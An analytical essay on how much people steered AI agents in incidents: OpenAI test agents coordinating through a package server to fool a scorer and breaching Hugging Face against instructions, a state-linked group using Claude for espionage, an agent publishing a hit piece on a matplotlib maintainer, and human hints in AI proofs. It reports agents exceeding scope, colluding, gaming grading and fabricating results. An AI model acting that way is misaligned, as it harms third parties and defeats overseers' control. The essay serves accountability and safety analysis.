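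No person types at that rate for that long, so the logs rule out a lone hacker at a keyboard. But a person could have given an agent a new instruction every few hours, and a conventional attack script can also produce thousands of actions. The content of the actions is more informative than their number. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, most of the actions failed, and the attacker quickly replaced failed approaches. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, was struck that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud system in a mode that only simulates the action. This behavior looks more like a language model exploring than a fixed script, but a person could have told the model to be careful.

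Most importantly, Hugging Face could see the attacker's activity only from the captured base onwards. If an employee had typed an instruction to an agent, it would have entered the run inside OpenAI's network, where Hugging Face had no logs.

Hugging Face's July analysis got two things wrong or only partly right, which shows how much it had to guess. It described the attacker as "the agent", although OpenAI's transcripts later showed that about 700 agents had taken part. It also inferred that the agent had come to steal the test's solutions, but the agents' reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs whether it was dealing with one agent or 700, so it probably wouldn't have spotted a person who occasionally advised one of them. The logs are still good evidence that the attack was automated, and they match OpenAI's records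 on when it happened and which systems were involved.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's technical report contains a good deal about what its employees saw before and during the attack. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but much of this information is embarrassing to the company, which would probably have left it out if it were inventing a story.

Agents had begun leaving one another notes on the package server in May, during training. By late that month an internal team had seen an agent use these notes and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control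 of it. The responders took the server offline and fixed the flaws they knew of, and the tests started again two days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the importance of the message board at the time.

Employees therefore knew that agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, which supports Hutchins's charge of recklessness. Nobody told the agents what to do next, so the employees weren't steering them, but the decision to resume is part of the setup of the later runs.

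There is no sign that OpenAI staff knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded from the technical report that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week late. This fits with OpenAI's message of 17 July, which asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. A company that knew it was the attacker would be unlikely to ask that unless it was building an alibi. However, a single employee acting in secret could also have misled colleagues, and checking for that requires the transcripts.

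### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI let outsiders read those transcripts. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report, describes their six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

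The visits were necessary because the early data had gaps. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company that picks the transcripts could leave out awkward ones, even unintentionally. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by the simple rule that the run had touched the agents' main message board during the week of the attack. Allowing for overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. Each included the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes to itself before acting. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The investigators also received a copy of the message board.

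About 1,200 agents used that board. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they discovered they could write messages into folder names on the package server. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a publicly available version.

The board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed other agents using the same server and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing on the board. About ten hours after it opened, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first one's notes and began assigning work to others. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received an assignment often passed parts of it on.

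The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. So much of the work on the board went into finding a way to fool the scorer.

Hugging Face became a target as part of that effort. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful. Its reasoning includes the idea of asking the other agents for credentials, and it posted that request. About a day later, another agent took up the search, found working credentials and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active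 on the board in that period took part.

This sequence is the best evidence that people didn't direct the attack. The investigators could trace the choice of target from one agent's reasoning to its message on the board, and then to the agents that acted on it, so they didn't have to rely on someone's later claim that an agent made the choice. Anyone secretly directing the attack would have had to plant the idea so that it seemed to originate in the agent's reasoning.

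The agents' mistake about the scorer also counts against the idea that a human directed them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already generated. An employee who wanted the agents to score well could simply have told them this, which would have made the attack on Hugging Face unnecessary. This doesn't rule out an employee who wanted a spectacular break-in for its own sake, but that person would have had to guide hundreds of agents towards Hugging Face while letting them waste days on a problem that didn't exist.

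The agents could also have carried out the break-in without a human expert. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step attacks.

### How many messages could a person have hidden?

To find out whether they were missing any agents, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and tried to trace each one to the action in a transcript that had produced it. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The check also bears on steering, because if employees had written a large share of the messages, many of the 100 could not have been traced to an agent.

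The check is much less sensitive to a few human messages. There were roughly 63,000 messages on the board that weren't files. Suppose an employee had secretly written one in every thousand, or about 63 of them. The chance that a random sample of 100 would contain none of the employee's messages is:

$$P(\text{none in the sample}) = (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.90$$

So if a person had written 63 messages, there would have been about a 90% chance that none of them were in the sample. If one had been, the investigators might have attributed it to a missing transcript, since they knew that some transcripts were incomplete.

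An employee would more likely have typed a message into an agent's run than posted one on a board made of folder names. The typed message would appear in the transcript if the transcript was complete. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. But most transcripts were missing small pieces, often because the agents' working environments had restarted. About 7% also contained commands that agents had faked as an experiment, which raises the wider question of how far to trust such records.

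People probably did affect the attack in one way, by supplying it with new participants. OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the board and joined in, though launching more copies of a test isn't an instruction to attack anyone.

The investigators couldn't explain how the attack wound down. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process killed them, because the agents hadn't been discussing an approaching end to their budgets. If a person did this, the intervention weakened the attack, so it doesn't suggest that anyone was helping the agents.

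### What the agents were told to do

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to examine, among other questions, the agents' prompts and instructions. They found that all or nearly all of the agents in the attack had started with an ExploitGym task. The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw in its target and warned that any other approach would fail the test. The attack on Hugging Face therefore went against the agents' instructions, and their reasoning shows that they recognized it as out of scope.

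Alderson reproduces the benchmark's standard task instructions, which are to gain control of a designated server and save the flag to a file. They are openly adversarial, as he points out, but don't mention Hugging Face. OpenAI may have changed them, since ExploitGym lets companies customize its templates. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's technical report omits the prompt the company used, and OpenAI didn't answer a question about the omission. The public therefore has to rely on the investigators' description. OpenAI could easily remove the doubt by publishing the prompt.

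After agents reached the message board, they received further requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and one of OpenAI's researchers suggested that this training might explain why agents obeyed one another so readily. The investigators had no mandate to look into this.

The benchmark also made cheating more attractive. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22% of tasks. An agent with an impossible task, a large budget and training in persistence has good reason to look for another way to pass. These conditions, which people set before the runs began, help explain the attack without implying that anyone steered it.

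### The terms of access

OpenAI set limits on the investigation and on what the investigators could publish. It set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the data came from 7 July or later. That left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report had contained more than 100. It also cut some of the background on how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

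They could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had locked it away and said that its own researchers had no access either. So they couldn't repeat the task to see whether the model would attack Hugging Face without help. They also had to request data from the company instead of searching its systems.

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They report that it made errors, often sided with the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. For the question of whether humans steered the agents, the more likely problem is that an AI reader looking for examples of cheating would pass over a stray human message because it hadn't been asked to look for one.

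The seven agreed questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and the influence of the benchmark. None was directly about whether a person intervened while the agents were working. The questions about instructions and the sequence of actions come close, and the answers mention no human participant. But that is weaker evidence that the agents acted alone than a search for human involvement that found none.

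A harsh critic could argue that the investigation wasn't independent at all, because the company under scrutiny chose the dates, could edit the text and will decide whether the same people come back after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. They explain that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These worries influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

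In their defence, the investigators argue that bringing in outside researchers early, while a company is still working out what happened, is very valuable. They praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and supplying data during a busy period. The three visits support their case. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their first two drafts, OpenAI gave them more data, which led them to expand and revise the report substantially. Outsiders who waited for complete independence might have received only the company's finished account.

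The objections are serious for anyone who wants to know how OpenAI's training produced this behaviour or whether it was part of a pattern. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR wanted investigations to ask how an agent's motives arose from its training, and the terms ruled that question out. The objections are less serious on whether a human directed the agents. To hide a director through editorial control, OpenAI would have had to remove that person's influence from over a thousand transcripts and a board of more than a million entries, and keep both consistent with each other and with Hugging Face's logs. It would have had to do this within weeks, while outsiders kept asking for more data, although it could have hidden one message to one agent with a single edit.

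## The view that people shape the result without steering the run

Some critics would still object to saying the agents acted on their own, even if OpenAI's transcripts are complete and nobody sent the agents a message during the attack on Hugging Face. People chose a hacking test, turned off the model's safeguards, built the harness and a leaky sandbox, and afterwards wrote the public account. In these critics' view, calling the agents "autonomous" gives a machine the credit or blame that belongs to a company. They can accept everything the outside investigators found about who sent which message, because their complaint is about what people did before and after the run.

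### A prompt loop and a blade without a lid

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, points out that a language model can act only through a harness. OpenAI joined a model without the usual safeguards to a harness equipped for hacking. Newport writes that such systems "are designed to" get around network restrictions and break into servers. He thinks the real issue was "OpenAI's sloppiness". He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, despite a warning that they could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

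After OpenAI published its technical report, Newport proposed calling these agents "prompt loops" in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* He argues that a company that lets a loop execute thousands of a model's suggestions unsupervised is playing a long game of telephone and should expect a garbled version of its goal at the end. He wants regulators to hold companies strictly liable for the damage. He also thinks the companies enjoy talk of rogue AI because it makes their products seem almost supernatural.

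Newport first explained the "swarm" as a few loops that each started helper loops to keep their prompts short, which is how popular coding agents work. On 1 September he corrected this part of the account, saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops. The correction matters for his argument because a designer whose harness creates helpers has decided that they will cooperate, whereas OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. Its harness therefore doesn't explain their cooperation, although the model's training in teamwork may.

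He also warns against reading the agents' written reasoning as a record of why they acted, since studies have found that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached an answer. This is a good objection to claims about an agent's motives, but a weaker one to the evidence about steering, which depends on where an idea first appears. If the suggestion to look for Hugging Face credentials appears in a model's output and in no earlier message from a person, then the model produced it, whether or not the surrounding reasoning shows how the model reached it.

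Luciano Floridi, who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, objects that words such as "escaped" and "gone rogue" shift the blame to the machine, as does the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel. Startmag's *Has OpenAI really lost control of its AI?* quotes Floridi's comparison of OpenAI to a cook who loosens the lid of a food processor, sets it to maximum and then issues a solemn statement about the soup on the ceiling. "The blade did not conspire against you," he says. "It simply spun." He still grants that a lot happened from an engineering perspective.

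The comparison works for responsibility but describes the agents poorly. A food processor without its lid throws soup every time, whereas about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched took part in the attack. The agents also went against instructions to use only the intended flaw in their target, and a food processor can't be given instructions.

### Doing what it was told

Scott Alexander answers this kind of argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He first lists the mitigating facts, including the hacking test, the missing guardrails and the possibly botched sandbox, and grants that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told. "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" he writes. Misalignment means that an AI pursues something its makers didn't intend, which can happen even when it follows its instructions. In the field's best-known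 thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips.

Alexander's reply depends on a claim about training. Early language models learned to predict text, and in practice they imitated the helpful character their makers asked for. Companies then turned them into agents by rewarding success at tasks such as coding and hacking. Alexander and others had predicted that this training would lead models to pursue success in ways nobody intended, and he considers the Hugging Face attack a textbook example.

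When he wrote, Alexander assumed that OpenAI's prompt hadn't ruled out hacking other companies. The investigators later found that the instructions did restrict the agents' methods, so he had conceded more than he needed to. Two experts in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagree on this point. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The instructions support Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research and said that breaking into another firm was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test.

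Newport and Alexander disagree less than their tone suggests. Newport denies that the model had malicious intent, and Alexander's argument doesn't depend on it. They differ over what needs fixing. Better sandboxes and liability rules would fix most of the problem if one company's carelessness caused it. But if training for success produces this behavior, it will recur even where nobody has been especially careless. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's kind of testing was "totally normal" and that the industry had done it for years. In his view, the difference was that the models had become more capable. This counts against blaming the setup alone, though other experts in the same article also thought the sandbox and monitoring were poor.

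### GTG-1002

The clearest figures for how much people contribute to an agent's work come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The report describes a criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic found the group using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organizations, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

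The operators first entered a target. Their harness, which Anthropic calls a framework, split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless and passed them to copies of Claude. The operators also claimed they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude mapped the target's systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported back. A person then approved the break-in. Claude collected passwords and tried them on other systems, and people authorized access to the sensitive ones. Finally, Claude sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, and people approved what to take.

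Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out "80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently" and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. Anthropic's shorter web post puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Approving a step during a run is a form of steering, so by Anthropic's own account people did steer this campaign, though rarely. The post still calls it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

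Anthropic also admits that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers therefore had to validate every result carefully, and a count of four to six decisions could easily leave out that human work.

The web post first said Claude made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The full report treats the pace as proof that the AI was working autonomously, but ordinary scanning software is just as fast, so the pace proves only that the work was automated.

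Security researchers complained that they couldn't check any of this. The offensive security specialist djnn, quoted in The Stack, said the report contained none of the usual markers, such as domain names or file fingerprints, that others could use to look for the attack on their own networks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still didn't know "how often humans had to intervene" or which tasks AI had sped up beyond what standard tools could do. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to believe. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she calls the operation "a hybrid model", with an AI coordinating the work under human direction. Mike Wilkes, who teaches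 at Columbia University and NYU, thought such critics were missing the point because, although the attacks were trivial, the AI's role in coordinating them was new.

Anthropic conceded a good deal in its reply. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the harness and that this was "the hardest part of this entire system" (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He added that the company had called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Anthropic had given the technical markers to partners privately. In December 2025, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies its models' dangerous capabilities, testified under oath to the U.S. House of Representatives. He acknowledged in his written statement that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various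 decision points".

Anthropic has since released more detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared GTG-1002 with other attackers among 832 accounts that the company had banned. The group used 30 known hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Its harness set it apart by letting Claude chain the techniques together and choose what to probe next. Guru, Moix and Klein also found that a person had directed the final step, downloading the data to the attackers' machine. In November, Anthropic had given an example that listed "Download complete results to local system" among Claude's autonomous actions. The two descriptions may refer to different downloads, but outsiders can't tell. These details answer part of Easterly's complaint, but they still come from Anthropic, which can only see what the attackers did through Claude.

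Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

### Eighty to ninety percent of what?

Anthropic has described its figure as a share of several different things. In the full report it is a share of "tactical work", and in the web post a share of "the campaign". Graham called it a share of the campaign's tasks in his written statement, but a share of "the work that previously required humans to do" in his spoken testimony. These shares could differ widely, because a task might be a single network scan or a week of planning, and some of the scans would never have needed a person. Anthropic says it analyzed the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't show the calculation.

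The full report also gives working times for Claude and the operator. In one example, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude works on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If we pair the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other, people supply about 3% to 5% of the working time. Claude's share is larger by this measure than in the headline figure, though both describe the same attack.

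A hypothetical campaign shows how much the result can depend on the choice of denominator. Suppose an agent takes 994 of the 1,000 actions in a campaign against one target, and the other 6 are human approvals. The agent works for 10 hours, and each approval takes 5 minutes. Before the campaign, people spent 200 hours building the harness, which they use against 30 targets in all.

| What we count | Calculation | People's share |
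|---|---|---|
| Actions | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Hours during the run | 0.5 of 10.5 | 5% |
| Hours, with the harness time divided among 30 targets | 7.2 of 17.2 | 42% |
| Hours, with all the harness time charged to this target | 200.5 of 210.5 | 95% |
| Decisions to proceed | 6 of 6 | 100% |

All five rows describe the same campaign. A company promoting its agent could report that the agent performed 99.4% of the actions, and a critic could reply that people made every decision to proceed. Both would be telling the truth. The agent's share of actions is also easy to inflate. If the agent scans another 9,000 addresses, the human share falls from 0.6% to 0.06%, even though people still make the same six decisions.

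The last row can be misleading too. An operator who approves every request without reading it is counted as making six decisions but contributes very little. To judge how much the approvals mattered, we would need to know how often the operators refused, changed the plan or sent Claude back to work, which Anthropic hasn't published.

A percentage is still useful if its author says what it is a percentage of and what it is meant to show. A defender who wants to know how many more attacks to expect should look at how much labor the AI saved, so Graham's estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team is more helpful than "80 to 90 percent". Someone deciding whom to blame should look at who made the decisions.

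### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The change addressed a request labeled "Good first issue", which the project's volunteers reserve for human newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and later a second post apologizing.

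Willison (2026) noticed crustacean emoji on the account's profile, a sign of OpenClaw, which is software for running personal AI agents. He judged the agent "autonomous enough" to have answered the rejection with its own post. Shambaugh lists further evidence in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The code, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. The posts were about 1,000 words each, contained invented facts and appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand.

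This evidence suggests that an AI wrote the posts, but a person could have asked for them. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* pointed to an earlier entry on the agent's blog that looked like a template, with blanks for a topic and a "key insight", and concluded that someone had probably directed the agent to churn out exaggerated posts. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), which relayed Shambaugh's account, said that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

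The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder reports that the operator apologized and denied commissioning the attack or reading it before publication. According to the statement, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. After that, most of the operator's messages were short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator only told it to act more professionally. The published statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the rest of the statement suggests that this was meant as a denial and is missing a "not".

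The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, push back and not "stand down", though it also says "Don't be an asshole". It doesn't mention Shambaugh and contains no request for an attack. The file invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator couldn't say when the line about not standing down appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own instructions. Critics overlook this possibility when they treat everything in a setup as a human choice.

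Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one or prompting a chatbot by hand. He was the target of the attack, but he set out the evidence on each side. Outsiders have no logs of the agent beyond its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The operator can't be identified, could have made up the file, and left the agent running for six days after the attack. His 20% estimate seems reasonable, because a single instruction sent during those 59 hours would have left no public trace.

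### Likely is not the same as chosen

Critics who emphasize setup are right about responsibility. A company or an individual operator can be at fault for harm that no person chose, and Newport's case for liability doesn't need a hidden operator. For example, OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse the package server and let the tests continue, and the operator of MJ Rathbun told an opinionated agent not to ask before responding to people. These critics also help us judge capability. Luca De Biase, an Italian journalist whom Startmag cites alongside Floridi, asked whether OpenAI's agent got out because it was very powerful or because the walls were weak, which readers can't tell from a headline about an "escape".

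The argument doesn't show that people chose what the agent did. Every run has a setup, whether somebody wanted the outcome or nobody foresaw it. People arranged the conditions in the GTG-1002, Hugging Face and matplotlib cases, but they didn't always choose the target. In GTG-1002, people picked the targets and approved the break-ins. At Hugging Face, the agents chose the target, according to the transcripts. In the matplotlib case, the agent probably picked Shambaugh, but the evidence is thin.

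A bank that sets impossible sales quotas makes it likely that some employees will open fake accounts. The quotas are a good reason to fine the bank, but they don't show that a director ordered any particular account. To show that, an investigator needs an order, an approval or a plan that names the account. Similarly, if someone ran MJ Rathbun's personality file through 100 similar rejections and 60 of the runs ended in an attack on the maintainer, that would show that the operator should have foreseen an attack, but not that the operator asked for one.

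## How much human help went into AI proofs

A computer can often check whether a mathematical result is correct, but not how much people helped to produce it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. Their checks confirmed the theorem, but the result would have been the same whether Alpöge had supplied every idea or only a one-sentence prompt.

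*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists human contribution and correctness as separate kinds of evidence. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) includes human supervision in a template for claims about AI: some tools will, "at some expense, and with some level of human supervision", accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. A complete claim replaces each "some" with specifics. A company that announces a theorem without stating the level of supervision has made an incomplete claim, just like one that announces a success without the number of attempts.

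### Ten problems and an unenforced rule

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a paper posing ten questions from their own research, to learn what AI systems could solve "on their own, without an expert in the loop". Each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online, so a model couldn't look it up. The eleven organizers encrypted their answers and released them about a week later. The test covered only the last stage of research, since people had already chosen the questions and built the theories behind them. Most of the ten were small steps from larger works.

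The rules barred people from assisting the models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. But in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which describes a stricter second round, the organizers write that they "did not enforce rules" in the first. Abouzaid and colleagues had asked that participants "ideally" share a complete transcript, and they had set no formal grading scheme. In their own trials, the organizers had given the best public models one attempt per question, with no follow-up, and the models had struggled with many of the questions. The organizers thought they could "coax the systems to produce better answers" by interacting with them.

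OpenAI entered an unreleased model that was still in training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at first thought six of the model's ten proofs were probably correct, but the company later withdrew one of the six, for problem 2. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision" in which staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

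Suggesting a strategy is steering and picking the best attempt is selection, but the requests for clarification are harder to classify. OpenAI writes that these requests made the reasoning easier to verify, and they give the model little help if an expert merely found a passage unclear. But an expert is most likely to ask about a step that doesn't work, and a request to expand that step shows the model where its error is.

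The Stack reports that OpenAI's researchers didn't keep clear records of the transcripts, so nobody can now count how often people helped. Pachocki, quoted in The Sociable, called the effort a "side-sprint" and admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts that "aim to simulate our manual interactions", which can illustrate what people typed but not when or how often. The researchers also devised a prompting technique meant to produce similar results without human help. When The Stack reported on it, they had tested it on only one proof, so it was still unclear whether the others had needed human help.

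Google DeepMind took a different approach with Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved six of the ten problems, according to most of the experts consulted, who disagreed only about problem 8. The paper's interaction card lists the human input as a prompt, with the problems "copy-pasted verbatim" from the organizers' file. The team also released the raw prompts and outputs, so readers can check them for human hints, though they have to trust that the release is complete.

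Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI at least partially solved eight problems between them, while the public managed three. The article says better unreleased models, better harnesses, or undisclosed help from mathematicians could explain the gap. It also reports that Google claimed "absolutely no human intervention".

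The two companies' lists narrow this down a little. Both companies claim to have solved problems 5, 9 and 10. Aletheia apparently solved them from the problem statements alone, so an AI system could do it without a person's hint, and OpenAI's model may not have needed one either. Only OpenAI lists problems 4 and 6. It says its model solved them later in the week, as its training continued, so improvements to the model, a useful suggestion from a person or both could explain those solutions.

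### What a hint is worth

The length of a message is a poor guide to how much it helped, so a company's report that staff typed only 50 words would be weak evidence that "limited human supervision" meant little help.

Suppose an agent can think of 100 methods that might prove a theorem, considers them all equally likely, and only one of them works. Information theory measures a message in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. Naming the right method conveys

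$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

A hint that narrows 100 equally likely methods to the right one contains about 6.6 bits of information, less than the eight bits a computer typically uses to store one letter of English text. Yet it may decide whether the agent succeeds. If each method takes a day to try and the agent has five days, it has a 5% chance of reaching the right method by itself. With the hint, it can start on the right method on the first day, though it still has to carry the method out.

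Now suppose a person replies "try again" after the agent's first attempt. This tells the agent that its last answer failed, which rules out one method and leaves 99:

$$\log_2 \frac{100}{99} \approx 0.014 \text{ bits}$$

If a proof checker has already rejected the attempt, the two-word reply adds no new information about the mathematics, and neither does a 500-word pep talk. Yet the pep talk is by far the largest of the three interventions by word count.

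Counting human messages doesn't measure how much help the agent got either. An expert could read each of the agent's plans and answer only "keep going" or "try again". If each answer rules out half of the remaining methods, seven answers are enough to pick one method out of 100, because 2⁷ is 128. Together they help as much as naming the method would, even though none of them contains any mathematics.

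The value of a hint also depends on the agent. If the agent gives the right method a probability *p*, naming the method conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is one bit when *p* is 1/2. Someone could estimate *p* by running the agent many times without the hint and counting how often it picks that method first. A transcript of one run shows what the person said but isn't enough to estimate *p*.

In First Proof, for example, the strategies seem to have come from OpenAI's model, and staff pointed out which ones to retry. If the model had produced five equally promising strategies, pointing to the right one would convey log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. That is more information than "try again" but less than a new idea. An even smaller hint was possible on several questions. Problem 4 was to determine whether an inequality holds for all polynomials of a certain kind. If the model was undecided, telling it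 "yes" would have supplied at most one bit, but would have saved it from looking for a counterexample.

This measure has limits. There is no fixed list of mathematical methods, and the agent may never have considered the idea that works. In that case *p* is close to zero, the formula gives a very large number, and it makes more sense to say that the person had the idea. How much a hint matters also depends on the number of agents. A company with 100 agents can try all 100 methods on the same day, so a hint that would have decided the outcome for one agent only saves the company money.

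### When encouragement is steering

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) that matter for the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised this figure to 67.2%. The result, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, involved a great many messages with little mathematical content.

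Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each handle part of a job. Anthropic credits two of them with the key mathematical ideas and 13 with contributing ideas to those two. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, and the rest checked arguments or helped write the paper. Throughout, Sumner mostly sent variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

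Anthropic thinks these messages helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. If so, they were steering, because they changed what the agent did next. But they are unlikely to have contained a mathematical idea. The seven-answer trick only works if the person can tell a promising plan from a hopeless one, and a non-mathematician could hardly do that from a list of failed ideas in number theory. So Sumner's lack of expertise is better evidence that Claude found the ideas than the brevity of the messages is.

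Anthropic describes Sumner's input as "mostly limited to" encouragement, and the encouragement as "mostly variants of" the two phrases, which leaves some room for doubt. A single message of another kind could have supplied 6.6 bits, and the post doesn't describe the exceptions. They may have been trivial, but Anthropic could easily show whether they were by publishing all of Sumner's messages.

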